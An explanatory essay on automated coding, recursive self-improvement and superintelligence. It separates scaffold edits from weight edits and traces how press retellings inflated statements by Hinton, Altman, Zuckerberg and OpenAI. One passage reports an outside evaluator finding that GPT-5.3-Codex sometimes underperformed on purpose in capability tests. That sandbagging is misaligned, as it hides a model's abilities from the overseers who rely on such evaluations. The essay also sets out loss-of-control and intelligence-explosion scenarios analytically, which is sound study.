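# "AI Is Writing Its Own Code": Automated Coding and Superintelligence in the Public Debate on AI Risk

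## What "AI is writing its own code" can mean

By late 2026, AI systems built by companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google write most of the new software inside those companies. Some people see this as an early sign of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses the best humans in nearly every intellectual field, and fear that humans would lose control of it, while others see a very good programming tool. The two sides often argue about different things, because people in the public debate on AI risk use the phrase "AI is writing its own code" for at least six different activities. Some of these are everyday work, others exist mainly as experiments, and nobody has yet managed the most ambitious one.

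### Weights, code and agents

A language model, the kind of AI behind Claude and ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text, one fragment at a time. Its output depends on its weights, which are billions of numbers that a computer multiplies and adds together to turn the incoming text into a prediction of what comes next. Engineers write a training program to set these numbers instead of entering them by hand. The program starts with arbitrary weights, runs the model on a huge body of text and measures how badly it predicts each next fragment. A mathematical procedure called gradient descent then works out what small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights encode the model's abilities. Later stages of training use other signals, such as whether a program the model wrote passes its tests, but the weights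 change in the same way. *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) points out that even when a model takes part in its own training, for example by supplying the practice material, gradient descent normally still determines how each weight changes.

Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, a start-up's announcement of a small coding model, illustrates the difference between weights and code. The company put Flint's weights, which are 40 billion numbers, online for download and separately released rec, a small program that runs them on a laptop. A programmer can read rec line by line and change what a line does, but has no manual showing which weights to change to make Flint better at, say, finding bugs.

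By itself, a language model only returns text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. Surrounding software gives the model a task, carries out the commands it writes (open this file, run that test), feeds back the results and prompts it for the next step. This loop can run for minutes or hours. Engineers call the software the harness or the scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026), a paper on coding agents that improve themselves, describes such a system as a pair (W, C), where W is the model's weights and C is the code around them, including the prompts, the tools and the checks on the output. Much of the confusion about AI "rewriting itself" disappears when speakers specify whether W or C has changed.

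The arrival of agents also explains why the subject became urgent when it did. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's essay on automating its own work, says that between 2023 and 2025 staff mostly asked chatbots for short snippets and pasted them into their files. Staff then moved to agents that edited whole files, and later to agents that run the code they write and delegate hours of work to other agents.

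### Six uses of the phrase

In the most everyday case, AI writes ordinary software for whoever needs it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, mentions the conversion of Bun, a tool that web developers use to run their programs, from one programming language to another. The conversion came to about 500,000 lines and took under two weeks. Such work is now routine, though not always at that scale. It doesn't change the AI that does it, and the model's weights were the same after converting Bun as before. "Its own" is wrong here because the code is Bun's.

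A second use of the phrase concerns the code of the company that makes the AI. This too is routine, and the best-known figure is Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026. The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, could suggest that this is the code Claude itself is made of. The figure covers the company's codebase, and a count of lines doesn't separate work on building AI models from other work. In April 2026, Anthropic reports, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call on another.) Those fixes made the software more reliable but did not make Claude more capable. On another occasion, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude took about two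 hours to trace the fault to a single obscure debugging setting. That repair did bear on building AI models.

The most literal case is an agent that edits the program wrapped around its model, the C in the pair. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system, a population of coding agents proposes changes to its own source code, a test scores the results, and the better variants go on to propose further changes. The model's weights stay frozen. Several research groups have built such systems, and the gains can be large. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on a Chinese technology news site, reports that one of them, ELITE, went from 60.0% to 85.6% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, with no change to the underlying model. How far this can go is unclear. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* argues that frozen weights plausibly set a ceiling, but warns against treating them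 as proof that progress will level off, because an agent that keeps changing its tools and checks may keep extending what it can do.

AI also writes and runs training experiments, which is closer to building the next model. With every release, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code has, and that nobody should expect a real training run to speed up nearly as much. At OpenAI, researchers use coding agents throughout the day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*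 (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AI routinely carries out experiments at both companies, but humans still largely choose what to investigate.

Changing a model's own weights is still experimental, and most attempts do it indirectly. In a system called SEAL, the model writes practice texts and settings for a short extra round of training, and gradient descent then updates the weights. The newsletter explainx, in *Thinking Machines debuts its first open-weight model*, reports a related demonstration in which the start-up's model Inkling carried out extra training on itself. *SIA* (2026) describes a system that can change both the scaffold and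 the weights.

Zhang and Li went further and removed gradient descent. Their model, which has 27 billion weights, answered 500 mathematics problems four times each. It compared its internal activity on the problems it got right with that on the problems it got wrong, and used the difference to write a short program that altered some of its weights. In every round, eight separate sessions each produced one candidate edit. The procedure graded every candidate on 500 hidden problems and merged the best one if it helped, and the altered model then began the next round. After five rounds, accuracy on another 500 problems not used in the selection had risen from 76.30% to 77.75%, a gain of about seven problems. No edit in the fifth round improved on the fourth. 虎嗅网 reports a larger gain in another experiment, 6.6 percentage points with improvement in eight consecutive rounds, but there the same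 method either did nothing for smaller models or damaged them.

Finally, the phrase can mean that AI designs and trains its successor. Anthropic reserves the term recursive self-improvement for AI that does this fully autonomously, and says the company is "not there yet". The nearest public case may be Flint, a laptop model from Recursive. Recursive used an automated research system, the Eureka Machine, which proposes ideas, implements them, tests them and uses the results to decide what to try next. It helped with nearly every part of the work, from the training data to the software that runs the finished model. It also searched for the model's basic design, starting from a layout with 35 billion weights and settling on one with 40 billion but fewer active at a time. The system did much more than help with coding, but people worked alongside it. A small team of people and agents finished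 Flint in under four months, and Recursive says the model may need more guidance than larger closed ones. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, able to set its own research questions with less human input, by March 2028, according to Fortune (2026).

### The self-rewriting machine

The frightening meaning of the phrase is much older than language models. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) spells out the argument's implicit step that the process can repeat, with a first AI creating a second and the second creating a third,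 each better at creating AI than the one before.

Good did not specify how the machine would do this. Around 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed a "seed AI", a program that understands its own source code and rewrites it, so that the improved program can rewrite itself better still. Ord traces the term "recursive self-improvement" to Yudkowsky. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares seed AI to a catalyst for a powder keg. Der Spiegel (2026) explained recursive self-improvement in a similar way, as a model that programs a more powerful copy of itself, which then does the same, a runaway process that both enthusiasts and worriers call "foom".

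The image of an AI rewriting its own code suits a program made of readable instructions, but it fits a language model badly, because the model's abilities are in its weights. An agent can improve the code that runs those weights, which may make the model faster or cheaper to run but leaves the weights unchanged. A more capable model usually needs new weights, and therefore a training run, which takes data, many chips and time. Zhang and Li's experiment is about as close as anyone has come to a seed AI made of weights. The model wrote forty candidate edits, and an external test was needed to pick the four that were merged, whereas a programmer improves faulty code by understanding what is wrong with it.

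The old picture still has some merit. Genewein and colleagues stress that digital systems have advantages that brains lack, because operators can copy them, pause them and move them to faster hardware. An AI can gain by running in more copies, or by running faster, without understanding its own weights.

Recursive self-improvement requires a loop in which AI builds better AI, which in turn is better at building AI. In the full form, no human directs the loop. Suppose that today's model writes training code, prepares data and runs experiments. A laboratory uses the results to train a new model from scratch, and the new model does the same jobs better. This is a loop even though no system has edited itself, and it resembles Good's machine that designs machines more than a seed AI. The loop can also run through data as well as code. Genewein and colleagues describe a version in which a model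 that reasons at length produces better training examples for the next one. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and a fair answer for 2026 would be the whole laboratory, including its staff and chips.

People differ widely on what counts as recursive self-improvement. Ord uses the term for everything from situations in which humans still do almost all the work to those in which AI does all of it, and includes gains that quickly fizzle out. Recursive self-improvement has begun by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's. Wen (2026), in the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, requires that a gain make the system better at producing further gains, which excludes a program that merely optimises something over and over. Wen finds that some systems have met this test in limited settings, but that none has shown unrestricted or reliably accelerating improvement. Two experts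 who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about whether AI "already improves itself".

Related terms cause similar trouble. An intelligence explosion now means an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and it may be fast or slow. The term is also used outside the specialist literature. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, for example, has reportedly described gains in coding as a path to "AI takeoff" inside the company (The Next Web, 2026). Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence more strictly than most, as a system that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. They also list routes to it that involve no recursion, such as training larger models on more data.

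### The chain of claims

When "AI is writing its own code" is offered as a warning, it usually combines five claims: AI writes code, this speeds up AI research, the speed-up compounds, superintelligence arrives, and humans lose control. The scenario *AI 2027* includes all five. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a general point about such pathways that applies here. Evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest, so each move from one step to the next needs its own argument.

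Nobody seriously disputes the opening claim any more. How much it speeds up research depends on how much of research is coding. If coding takes half of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic ran into it when its engineers merged more code and human review of that code became a bottleneck. OpenAI likewise expects its overall pace of progress to lag behind its figures for code and experiments.

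Faster research also does not necessarily compound. A laboratory that doubles its speed and stays at that speed has gained a great deal, but without an intelligence explosion. For the pace to keep rising, each improvement must speed up the search for the next one by more than the growing difficulty of finding improvements slows it down. Anthropic describes three possible futures, which differ in whether gains compound and whether humans still direct the research. In the first, the trend stalls because chips or energy run short, or because more training does not produce good research judgement. In the second, efficiency gains compound while humans continue to choose directions and judge results. AI builds its own successors only in the third. Anthropic thinks it is heading into the second, so in its view gains can compound before AI is fully autonomous.

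Even an accelerating process may level off, either before it reaches superintelligence or far beyond it. Ord, who studies the mathematics of the most explosive cases, expects something to stop real growth before it follows the steepest curves to their end, but the equations do not determine the level of ability at which that would happen.

Loss of control, a state in which humans can no longer correct, restrain or shut down AI systems, also needs its own evidence, about how the systems behave and how well people can supervise them. Anthropic suggests it could come about if the occasional misbehaviour of today's models compounds as models build their successors, and becomes harder to understand with each generation. It also allows that well-behaved models might find safety methods that humans have missed. Sienicki and Sienicki add that AI abilities may grow faster than the means of controlling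 them while control is still adequate. But control can also fail with systems that fall well short of superintelligence, if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to decisions that matter, so the last claim in the chain could come true even if the middle ones are false.

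## How the claim changed between laboratories and headlines

Between October 2023 and September 2026, a few statements by well-known researchers and companies spread the idea of AI that writes its own code far beyond specialists. Several described people using AI for programming or research, a routine use of the phrase, but reached readers as news of machines that remake themselves. Journalists made some of these changes, and the speakers made others, sometimes within a single paragraph.

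### Hinton's answer on *60 Minutes*

On 8 October 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, a British computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks and had left Google earlier that year. In the transcript, CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise* (2023), Hinton explains that people design only the learning algorithm, and that the algorithm and the data then produce a network nobody fully understands. The interviewer, Scott Pelley, then asks what would follow from such systems writing and running their own code. Hinton calls this a serious worry, because systems might escape control by "writing their own computer code to modify themselves".

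The question and the answer concern different activities. Chatbots in 2023 already wrote short programs and could run them with the right supporting software. That is different from changing their own scaffold or weights. Hinton went from one to the other in a sentence without explaining how the first leads to the second.

In a separate written summary, CBS News replaced Pelley's question with a statement that AI systems already write computer code and put Hinton's warning straight after it, which made a routine activity look like the first step in AI escaping human control. Fortune (2023) was more careful about timing, reporting that systems might "eventually" be able to modify themselves, but it described this as "going rogue", a phrase that is not in the transcript. A DP Tribune headline the next day, *'Godfather of AI,' ex-Google researcher* (2023), described AI as escaping control by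 "rewriting its own code". Hinton had spoken of writing code, and the change to "rewriting" recalls the older idea of a seed AI.

BGR's *'Godfather Of AI' Says That AI Could Take Over* went furthest. It reported that AI could rewrite its code, escape human control and in effect take over the world, all within five years. Hinton mentioned five years in reply to a question about reasoning, saying that AI "may well" reason better than people by then. In another answer, he called a takeover a possibility and added that he was not saying it would happen. BGR combined three hedged replies into one timetable. But the alarm came from Hinton himself, who said on television that self-modification could lead to humans losing control.

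### Altman's larva and Zuckerberg's glimpses

In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that "the takeoff has started". His evidence was more modest. Scientists were telling the company that AI made them two or three times as productive, and researchers could use AI to look for better algorithms and so build better AI. Altman wrote that this was not the same as an AI "completely autonomously updating its own code", but he called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", which suggests that he expected it to develop into the full version.

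Kahn (2025), in the Fortune newsletter *Past the event horizon?*, reported the distinction accurately, explaining that Altman meant researchers using AI to develop better AI. The photo caption and web address were less careful. According to the caption, Altman was announcing the point "at which AI begins to improve itself", and the address contains the words "AI has begun to modify and improve its own code". Anyone who saw only the link got the claim that Altman had set aside. The word "takeoff" added to the confusion. Kahn explained it as the moment AI begins to improve itself, and if that is what it means, Altman's opening line conflicts with his later disclaimer.

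IBTimes UK's *'The Takeoff Has Started'* reversed Altman's disclaimer. Its headline attributed to him the claim that AI is "already rewriting its own code", and the first sentence added the word "independently". Several paragraphs later, it quotes his remark that this is not what he means. The article follows Kahn's newsletter point by point, and the two share a misquotation ("passed the event horizon", where Altman wrote "past"), so one probably drew on the other.

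Both articles then turned to the Darwin Gödel Machine. This research system raised its score on the software-repair test SWE-bench from 20% to 50% over 80 rounds of changes to its own scaffold. The phrase "rewriting its own code" is literally true here, and Kahn mentions that the improvements still worked when the researchers swapped in a different underlying model. The experiment is evidence that agents can improve their own scaffolding, but it is weak evidence for what Altman was describing, a company's researchers working faster.

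Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was less guarded. He opened his letter *Personal Superintelligence*, published on 30 July 2025, by reporting "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves". He called the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable" and wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". The letter gives no example, but he gave one the same day on a call with investors, transcribed in Meta (2025). He said that teams at Meta had adapted Llama 4, the company's language model, to build agents that help improve the Facebook algorithm to increase quality and engagement. He called this "fairly profound" but said that it was happening "in low volume" and had probably not done much for the quarter's earnings.

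"Improving themselves" was a generous description of what Zuckerberg made public. The agents in this example improve the system that runs Facebook's feed, and leave Llama 4 no more capable than before. Later in the call, he described self-improvement as an important area of research for which a method still had to be developed. He also said he didn't want to go into the details of that research, so Meta may have had better examples that it didn't share.

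News outlets strengthened Zuckerberg's claim. Slashdot's *Zuckerberg Says Meta's AI Systems Have Begun Improving Themselves* dropped the word "glimpses" from its headline. Live Science's *Meta AI takes first step to superintelligence* opened by reporting that researchers at Meta claimed to have watched the systems improve "without human input". The letter mentions neither the researchers nor the absence of humans, and Meta's teams had built the Facebook agents. For support, Live Science cited the Gödel Agent, a system from the University of California, Santa Barbara, that can read and change its own codebase. As with Altman, a laboratory prototype that does edit its own code was used to support a claim about a company's product that may not.

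The Independent's *Meta warns its AI is showing signs of self-improving* (2025) kept the sense of early signs but turned Zuckerberg's boast into a warning. His letter had been optimistic about what superintelligence would do for people. Al-Sibai, in the technology magazine Futurism, asked for extraordinary evidence and thought Zuckerberg's claim was a fib, a very generous reading of the facts, or a clue to something enormous.

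### "Instrumental in creating itself"

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for coding agents, on 5 February 2026. The announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), called it the company's first model that was "instrumental in creating itself" and, unlike Meta's letter, listed what the model had done.

Researchers used early versions of the model to monitor its training run and find faults in it. The model also tracked patterns throughout training, proposed fixes and built applications that let people compare its behaviour with that of earlier models. Engineers used Codex to adapt the model's harness. When users met strange failures, staff used Codex to find errors in how the harness assembled the model's input and to work out why the system rarely reused results it had already computed. During the launch, Codex adjusted the number of chips in use as traffic changed.

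Some of the work was plain data analysis. One researcher wanted to know how much more the new model got done in each turn of a conversation. The model wrote a few simple text-matching rules to spot things like clarifying questions and annoyed replies, ran them over all the session logs and produced a report. A data scientist puzzled by odd results from early testing built new data pipelines with it, and it then summarised thousands of data points in under three minutes.

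In most of these examples, people are using a tool, but OpenAI's summary describes the team as "blown away" by how much Codex could "accelerate its own development". The phrase "its own" covers several different kinds of work. Early versions helped people train and deploy later versions, so the model that helped was not quite the same as the model it helped to make. The harness work comes closest to an agent editing the program around itself, although engineers were directing it. The help with the training run is closer to building the next model, and it matters more for the argument about superintelligence than fixing a cache does. But none of the examples shows a model designing and training its successor, which is what "creating itself" most naturally suggests.

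OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports on the model's abilities and risks. It covers "AI self-improvement", one of three areas in which OpenAI tests for dangerous capabilities. A model counts as "High" in this area if it is equivalent to a good mid-career research engineer. OpenAI ruled this out for GPT-5.3-Codex, but it could not rule out the High level in cybersecurity, so the company treated the model as if it had reached that level.

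The verdict on self-improvement rested on two evaluations. In the first, the model had to reproduce changes that staff had made to a large internal codebase, and hidden tests checked whether the result worked. It did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. The second used 20 real problems from OpenAI's research and engineering, each of which had delayed a major project by at least a day. The model received the code and the records of the runs and had to explain what had gone wrong. It scored slightly lower than its predecessor.

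On the same day, OpenAI said its new model had been instrumental in creating itself and reported that it was no better than the previous model at diagnosing the faults that hold up AI research. These statements are compatible, because an assistant can save a team a great deal of time without being able to do any member's job, and a score on 20 problems is a coarse measure. Another reason for caution about the score is that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the model sometimes underperformed on purpose in question-and-answer tests of its abilities, for instance in biology, although the system card doesn't report this for the self-improvement tests. Still, the announcement gave the model's cybersecurity rating but left out its self-improvement rating, which was the one relevant to the claim that the model had been instrumental in creating itself.

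The phrase "helped build itself" spread through headlines, including NBC News' *OpenAI says new coding model helped build itself* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new coding model GPT-5.3-Codex helped build itself*. It is a fair summary of OpenAI's wording, even a little restrained, because "helped" is weaker than "instrumental". Some articles went further than their headlines. NBC News began by declaring that AI was entering an era of self-improvement. Mashable's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that helped build itself* connected the news to the singularity, a supposed tipping point after which technology improves itself in an uncontrolled explosion, and said there were now real-world examples of AI improving itself. It then added that this was according to the companies, and that nobody outside knew how much the model had contributed. PCMag's *OpenAI's Newest GPT Model Helped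 to Build Itself* had almost the same headline, but the article made clear that the model was not the main tool in its own development.

Some outlets dropped even "helped", which brought a correction within hours. Ars Technica's *With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI pitches Codex for more than just writing code* (2026) called headlines like "Codex built itself" an overstatement and noted that OpenAI had not made that claim. It pointed out that other software companies also use AI to manage deployments, debug and handle test results. This is right about the tasks, but at most companies the software being repaired is not an AI model that will help with the next round of repairs. Landymore, in *OpenAI’s Latest AI Was Created Using “Itself,” Company Claims*, asked whether this was the long-awaited sign of recursive self-improvement and answered "Not quite", because the model had helped human coders with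 some of their tasks. Landymore also collected reactions from social media, including one newsletter writer's "so it begins!"

Policy writers also took it seriously. A week later, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, opened with the new model but attributed the claim that the model "helped to engineer itself" to the company.

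### Shumer's essay and after

The claim reached its largest audience through "Something Big Is Happening", an essay that the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published that same month. It has reportedly had more than 80 million views, according to Wikipedia's article on it. Shumer was writing for people who had not been following AI. He told them that the newest model seemed to show something like judgement and taste. He also repeated OpenAI's claim as "The AI helped build itself" and told them to read that again.

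Shumer also added an argument that was not in the announcement. Laboratories had made AI good at coding first, he wrote, because building AI takes a lot of code. He argued that an AI that writes code can therefore help build its next version, which will be smarter, write better code and build a smarter version still. This is Good's intelligence explosion, driven by programming. The list of tasks in OpenAI's announcement doesn't establish whether better code makes a smarter model, or whether the gains would compound.

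Readers took the claim further. TechRadar's *I tried to tell you about living in AI Time*, a column meant to reassure people, compared the news to a robot that builds its own legs and then chases the writer around the room. The columnist wrote that the fear had always been of AIs that see a better way and pursue it "without human intervention", but OpenAI's staff had been involved in nearly everything on the company's list. In *AI is improving itself*, the blogger mickmel recalled once saying of the *AI 2027* scenario that everything would depend on whether AI was ever smart enough to improve itself. After reading Shumer, the blogger concluded, "Now it can." The Wikipedia article's summary describes Shumer as "noting" that AI has become capable of creating self-improving systems, a verb that treats the disputed part as established.

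Critics responded quickly. Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, called the essay "weaponized hype" and said it got facts wrong, especially about the systems' reliability. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI completes complex tasks at record speed but called the rest of the essay irresponsible.

In June 2026 the claim reappeared on a Chinese technology site, applied to a much more ordinary system, a program that fills in tax returns. 新智元's *OpenAI曝光“自进化”AI* (2026) described a "self-evolving" AI that had raised its own accuracy from 25% to 86% in six weeks, and presented it as the latest step on a hidden path that began with GPT-5.3-Codex helping to build itself. OpenAI and the holding company Thrive Holdings had built the program, Tax AI, for accountants, and the percentages refer to fields it completed correctly.

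According to the report, nobody had retrained the model or rewritten the code. But the report also describes how Codex found the bugs, wrote the fixes and ran the tests, so Codex did rewrite the code. People were still involved, since OpenAI's engineers had worked beside the accountants for six months and the accountants' corrections fed into the process. A program that gets better at tax returns because an agent keeps repairing it is useful and fairly new, but it is still ordinary software.

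### "Not there yet"

Anthropic's essay "When AI builds itself", published on 4 June 2026, posed a different problem for reporters. The company presented automated coding as a possible route to recursive self-improvement and loss of control, but insisted that AI had not reached that point and might never do so. The title is ambiguous because "when" can introduce a forecast or something that already happens.

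Stokel-Walker's (2026) Scientific American article, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, handled the claim well. It cited the share of code that Claude writes, quoted the company's statement that full self-improvement was neither here nor inevitable, and gave critics much of the space. But it altered the claim in two small ways. Anthropic had written that self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for", while the article said AI was possibly "on the cusp" of it. Anthropic also reserves the term recursive self-improvement for AI that builds its successor fully autonomously, while the article set a lower bar of "little human input". The Next Web's headline distorted the claim more by saying that Claude writes 80% of "its own code".

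The critics Stokel-Walker cited mostly questioned Anthropic's motives. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, did not believe the company's accompanying call for an option to slow down was genuine. Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public days earlier, and sceptics suspected that startling claims about its technology were good for business. A possible commercial motive is a reason to check the claims, but it has no bearing on whether they are true.

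By September the term "recursive self-improvement" was common enough for general news outlets to explain it, partly because OpenAI had announced that it now had an automated research intern. Pogorelec (2026) covered the announcement for the security site Help Net Security in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. "On the road" is a reasonable description, because OpenAI has said that it wants an automated AI researcher next. But the title also suggests that self-improving AI is a settled goal, whereas OpenAI had written that the benefits of automated research did not necessarily mean it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement.

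*What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer published by Fortune, noted near the top that companies disagree on the definition, and that some count any feedback from AI into better models. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, said that people had for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next one, so by the broad definition recursive self-improvement was not new. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, replied that AI was doing more and more of the research and getting close to full autonomy, and called this "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". Fortune's headline quoted Aguirre without the "probably" and identified him only as a physics professor.

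*What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), an article on the news site Axios, also paired an alarming opening with more cautious reporting further down. It appeared under a picture of a bomb made of circuits and began with AI "learning to make itself unstoppable", though the usual definitions of self-improvement don't include being unstoppable. Later, a "reality check" reported critics' view that the milestone had more to do with automated coding than with approaching doom, and the article ended by saying that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet".

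### What the retellings have in common

These are prominent episodes, not a sample of all coverage, so they can't show how often reporters get the subject wrong, but they do show three ways the claim tends to change. First, a tool is described as an actor, as when OpenAI's staff used a model to debug a training run and, after a few retellings, the model was said to have built itself. Second, a partial contribution is reported as a total one, either because the word "helped" is dropped or because a claim about most of a company's new code is repeated as a claim about the AI's own code. Third, a forecast is reported as present fact, as when the IBTimes UK headline presented what Altman had called larval as fully developed.

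Three outlets, each writing about a different system, added the claim that the AI worked without people. IBTimes UK wrote "independently", Live Science "without human input" and TechRadar "without human intervention". The original statements did not support these phrases. This is a larger error than exaggerating how much the AI did, because people still direct the work in the loop that laboratories run today, but would not in full recursive self-improvement. A story that leaves them out describes full recursive self-improvement instead of the current loop.

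Careful reporting was easy to find, often in the same article as careless reporting. Kahn, PCMag, the Associated Press and Scribner all drew the distinction in the text, but a headline, caption or opening line blurred it, so people who scrolled past the article would have missed the distinction.

The companies themselves used the phrases "creating itself" and "improving themselves", so the imprecise language did not come only from the press. Some alarming versions of the claim were also faithful to their sources, since Hinton, Anthropic and Aguirre each meant to warn that AI that builds AI could escape human control. Pointing out that GPT-5.3-Codex only debugged a training run corrects a headline but does not address their warning, which is about what such help becomes as the models improve.

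## The view that automated coding is the first stage of an intelligence explosion

People who see automated coding as a warning think that coding is the first large part of AI research that AI has taken over, that the other parts will follow, and that AI will then improve much faster than it did when people did the work. Few of them think that a program that writes good code is itself close to superintelligence. Some of them run the companies building these systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower development, and his first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about the summer.

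### A growing workforce of AI researchers

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) set out the argument in September. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton. Many of the 22 work at universities, although sceptics often attribute such claims to company marketing.

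In their account, AI systems add to a laboratory's workforce as they get better and faster at research, and the larger workforce builds better AI, which adds to the workforce again. If an improvement means a model needs less computing power, the laboratory can run more copies on the same chips, and if it makes the model more capable, each copy does better work. Chan and colleagues focus on improvements in software, which for them includes algorithms, data and research methods as well as code, because a laboratory can put a better model to work almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

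The automated workforce could number in the millions, compared with the thousands of people the leading companies now employ. OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day, and in one test of AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, each working a full day. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about ten times in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million. But the estimate is for a future model that matches top researchers and costs no more to run than today's models. It also applies only if the company uses all of its capacity for running models on research, leaving none for customers.

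Chan and colleagues argue that extra researchers would matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is suggestive, but losing staff may hurt a laboratory more than gaining staff helps it, because the new researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

Other technologies have feedback loops too. Better chips, for example, run better software for designing chips. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ in how much of the research it takes over. As AI replaces people on more tasks, each improvement speeds up a larger share of the next round of research. They calculate that with full automation, even today's rate of efficiency gains would multiply the AI workforce by 100 within months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to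 grow that much.

They also discuss what could slow the loop, such as good ideas becoming harder to find, and judge the evidence mixed but consistent with an intelligence explosion. They think productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would start one but are probably getting close.

### Why AI research might come early

Chan and colleagues expect AI to take over AI research before most other work. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, so an agent can do it without a laboratory or a robot. Much of it also has a clear measure of success. An agent that changes a training program can run it and find out within minutes or hours whether the model learned faster, whereas testing an idea in biology may require slow and expensive experiments. AI companies also know their own work better than anyone else's and have detailed records of it to train on. And they have a strong motive,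 because whoever automates AI research first gains a large advantage over competitors.

AI is already automating work beyond coding. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Chan and colleagues also extrapolate from measurements by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert, and the length of task that AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that take a human expert several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation tentative and note that GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks from OpenAI's research that experienced staff can complete.

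### The milestones of *AI 2027*

The best-known version of the view is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario that describes month by month how a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its research and ends up with superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. The group forecast good coding and superintelligence separately, and wrote a long supplement about how a laboratory would get from one to the other. Readers sometimes mistakenly think the scenario treats good coding as an early form of superintelligence.

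In that supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a "superhuman coder" exists in March 2027 and ask what would follow. They define four milestones and estimate a multiplier for each, which is the number of weeks people working alone would need to match one week of software progress made with the AI's help. They also estimate how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or additional computing power for training.

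| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier | Time people alone would need to reach the next milestone | Median forecast | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding work of the best human coder in AI research, faster and in many cheap copies | 5 | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | March 2027 (assumed) | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and in many cheap copies | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 | August 2027 |
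| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, much better than the best human | 2,000 | – | April 2028 | December 2027 |

The step from coder to researcher would take people about four years. The forecast is that it will take about four months, because AI will make the work 5 times faster at the start of the step and 25 times faster by the end. Each later step would take people roughly five times as long as the one before, but the speedup from AI grows by even more, so the steps don't get longer. The last step would take people 95 years and is forecast to take about two months. If the speedup grew more slowly than the difficulty of the work, each step would take longer than the one before.

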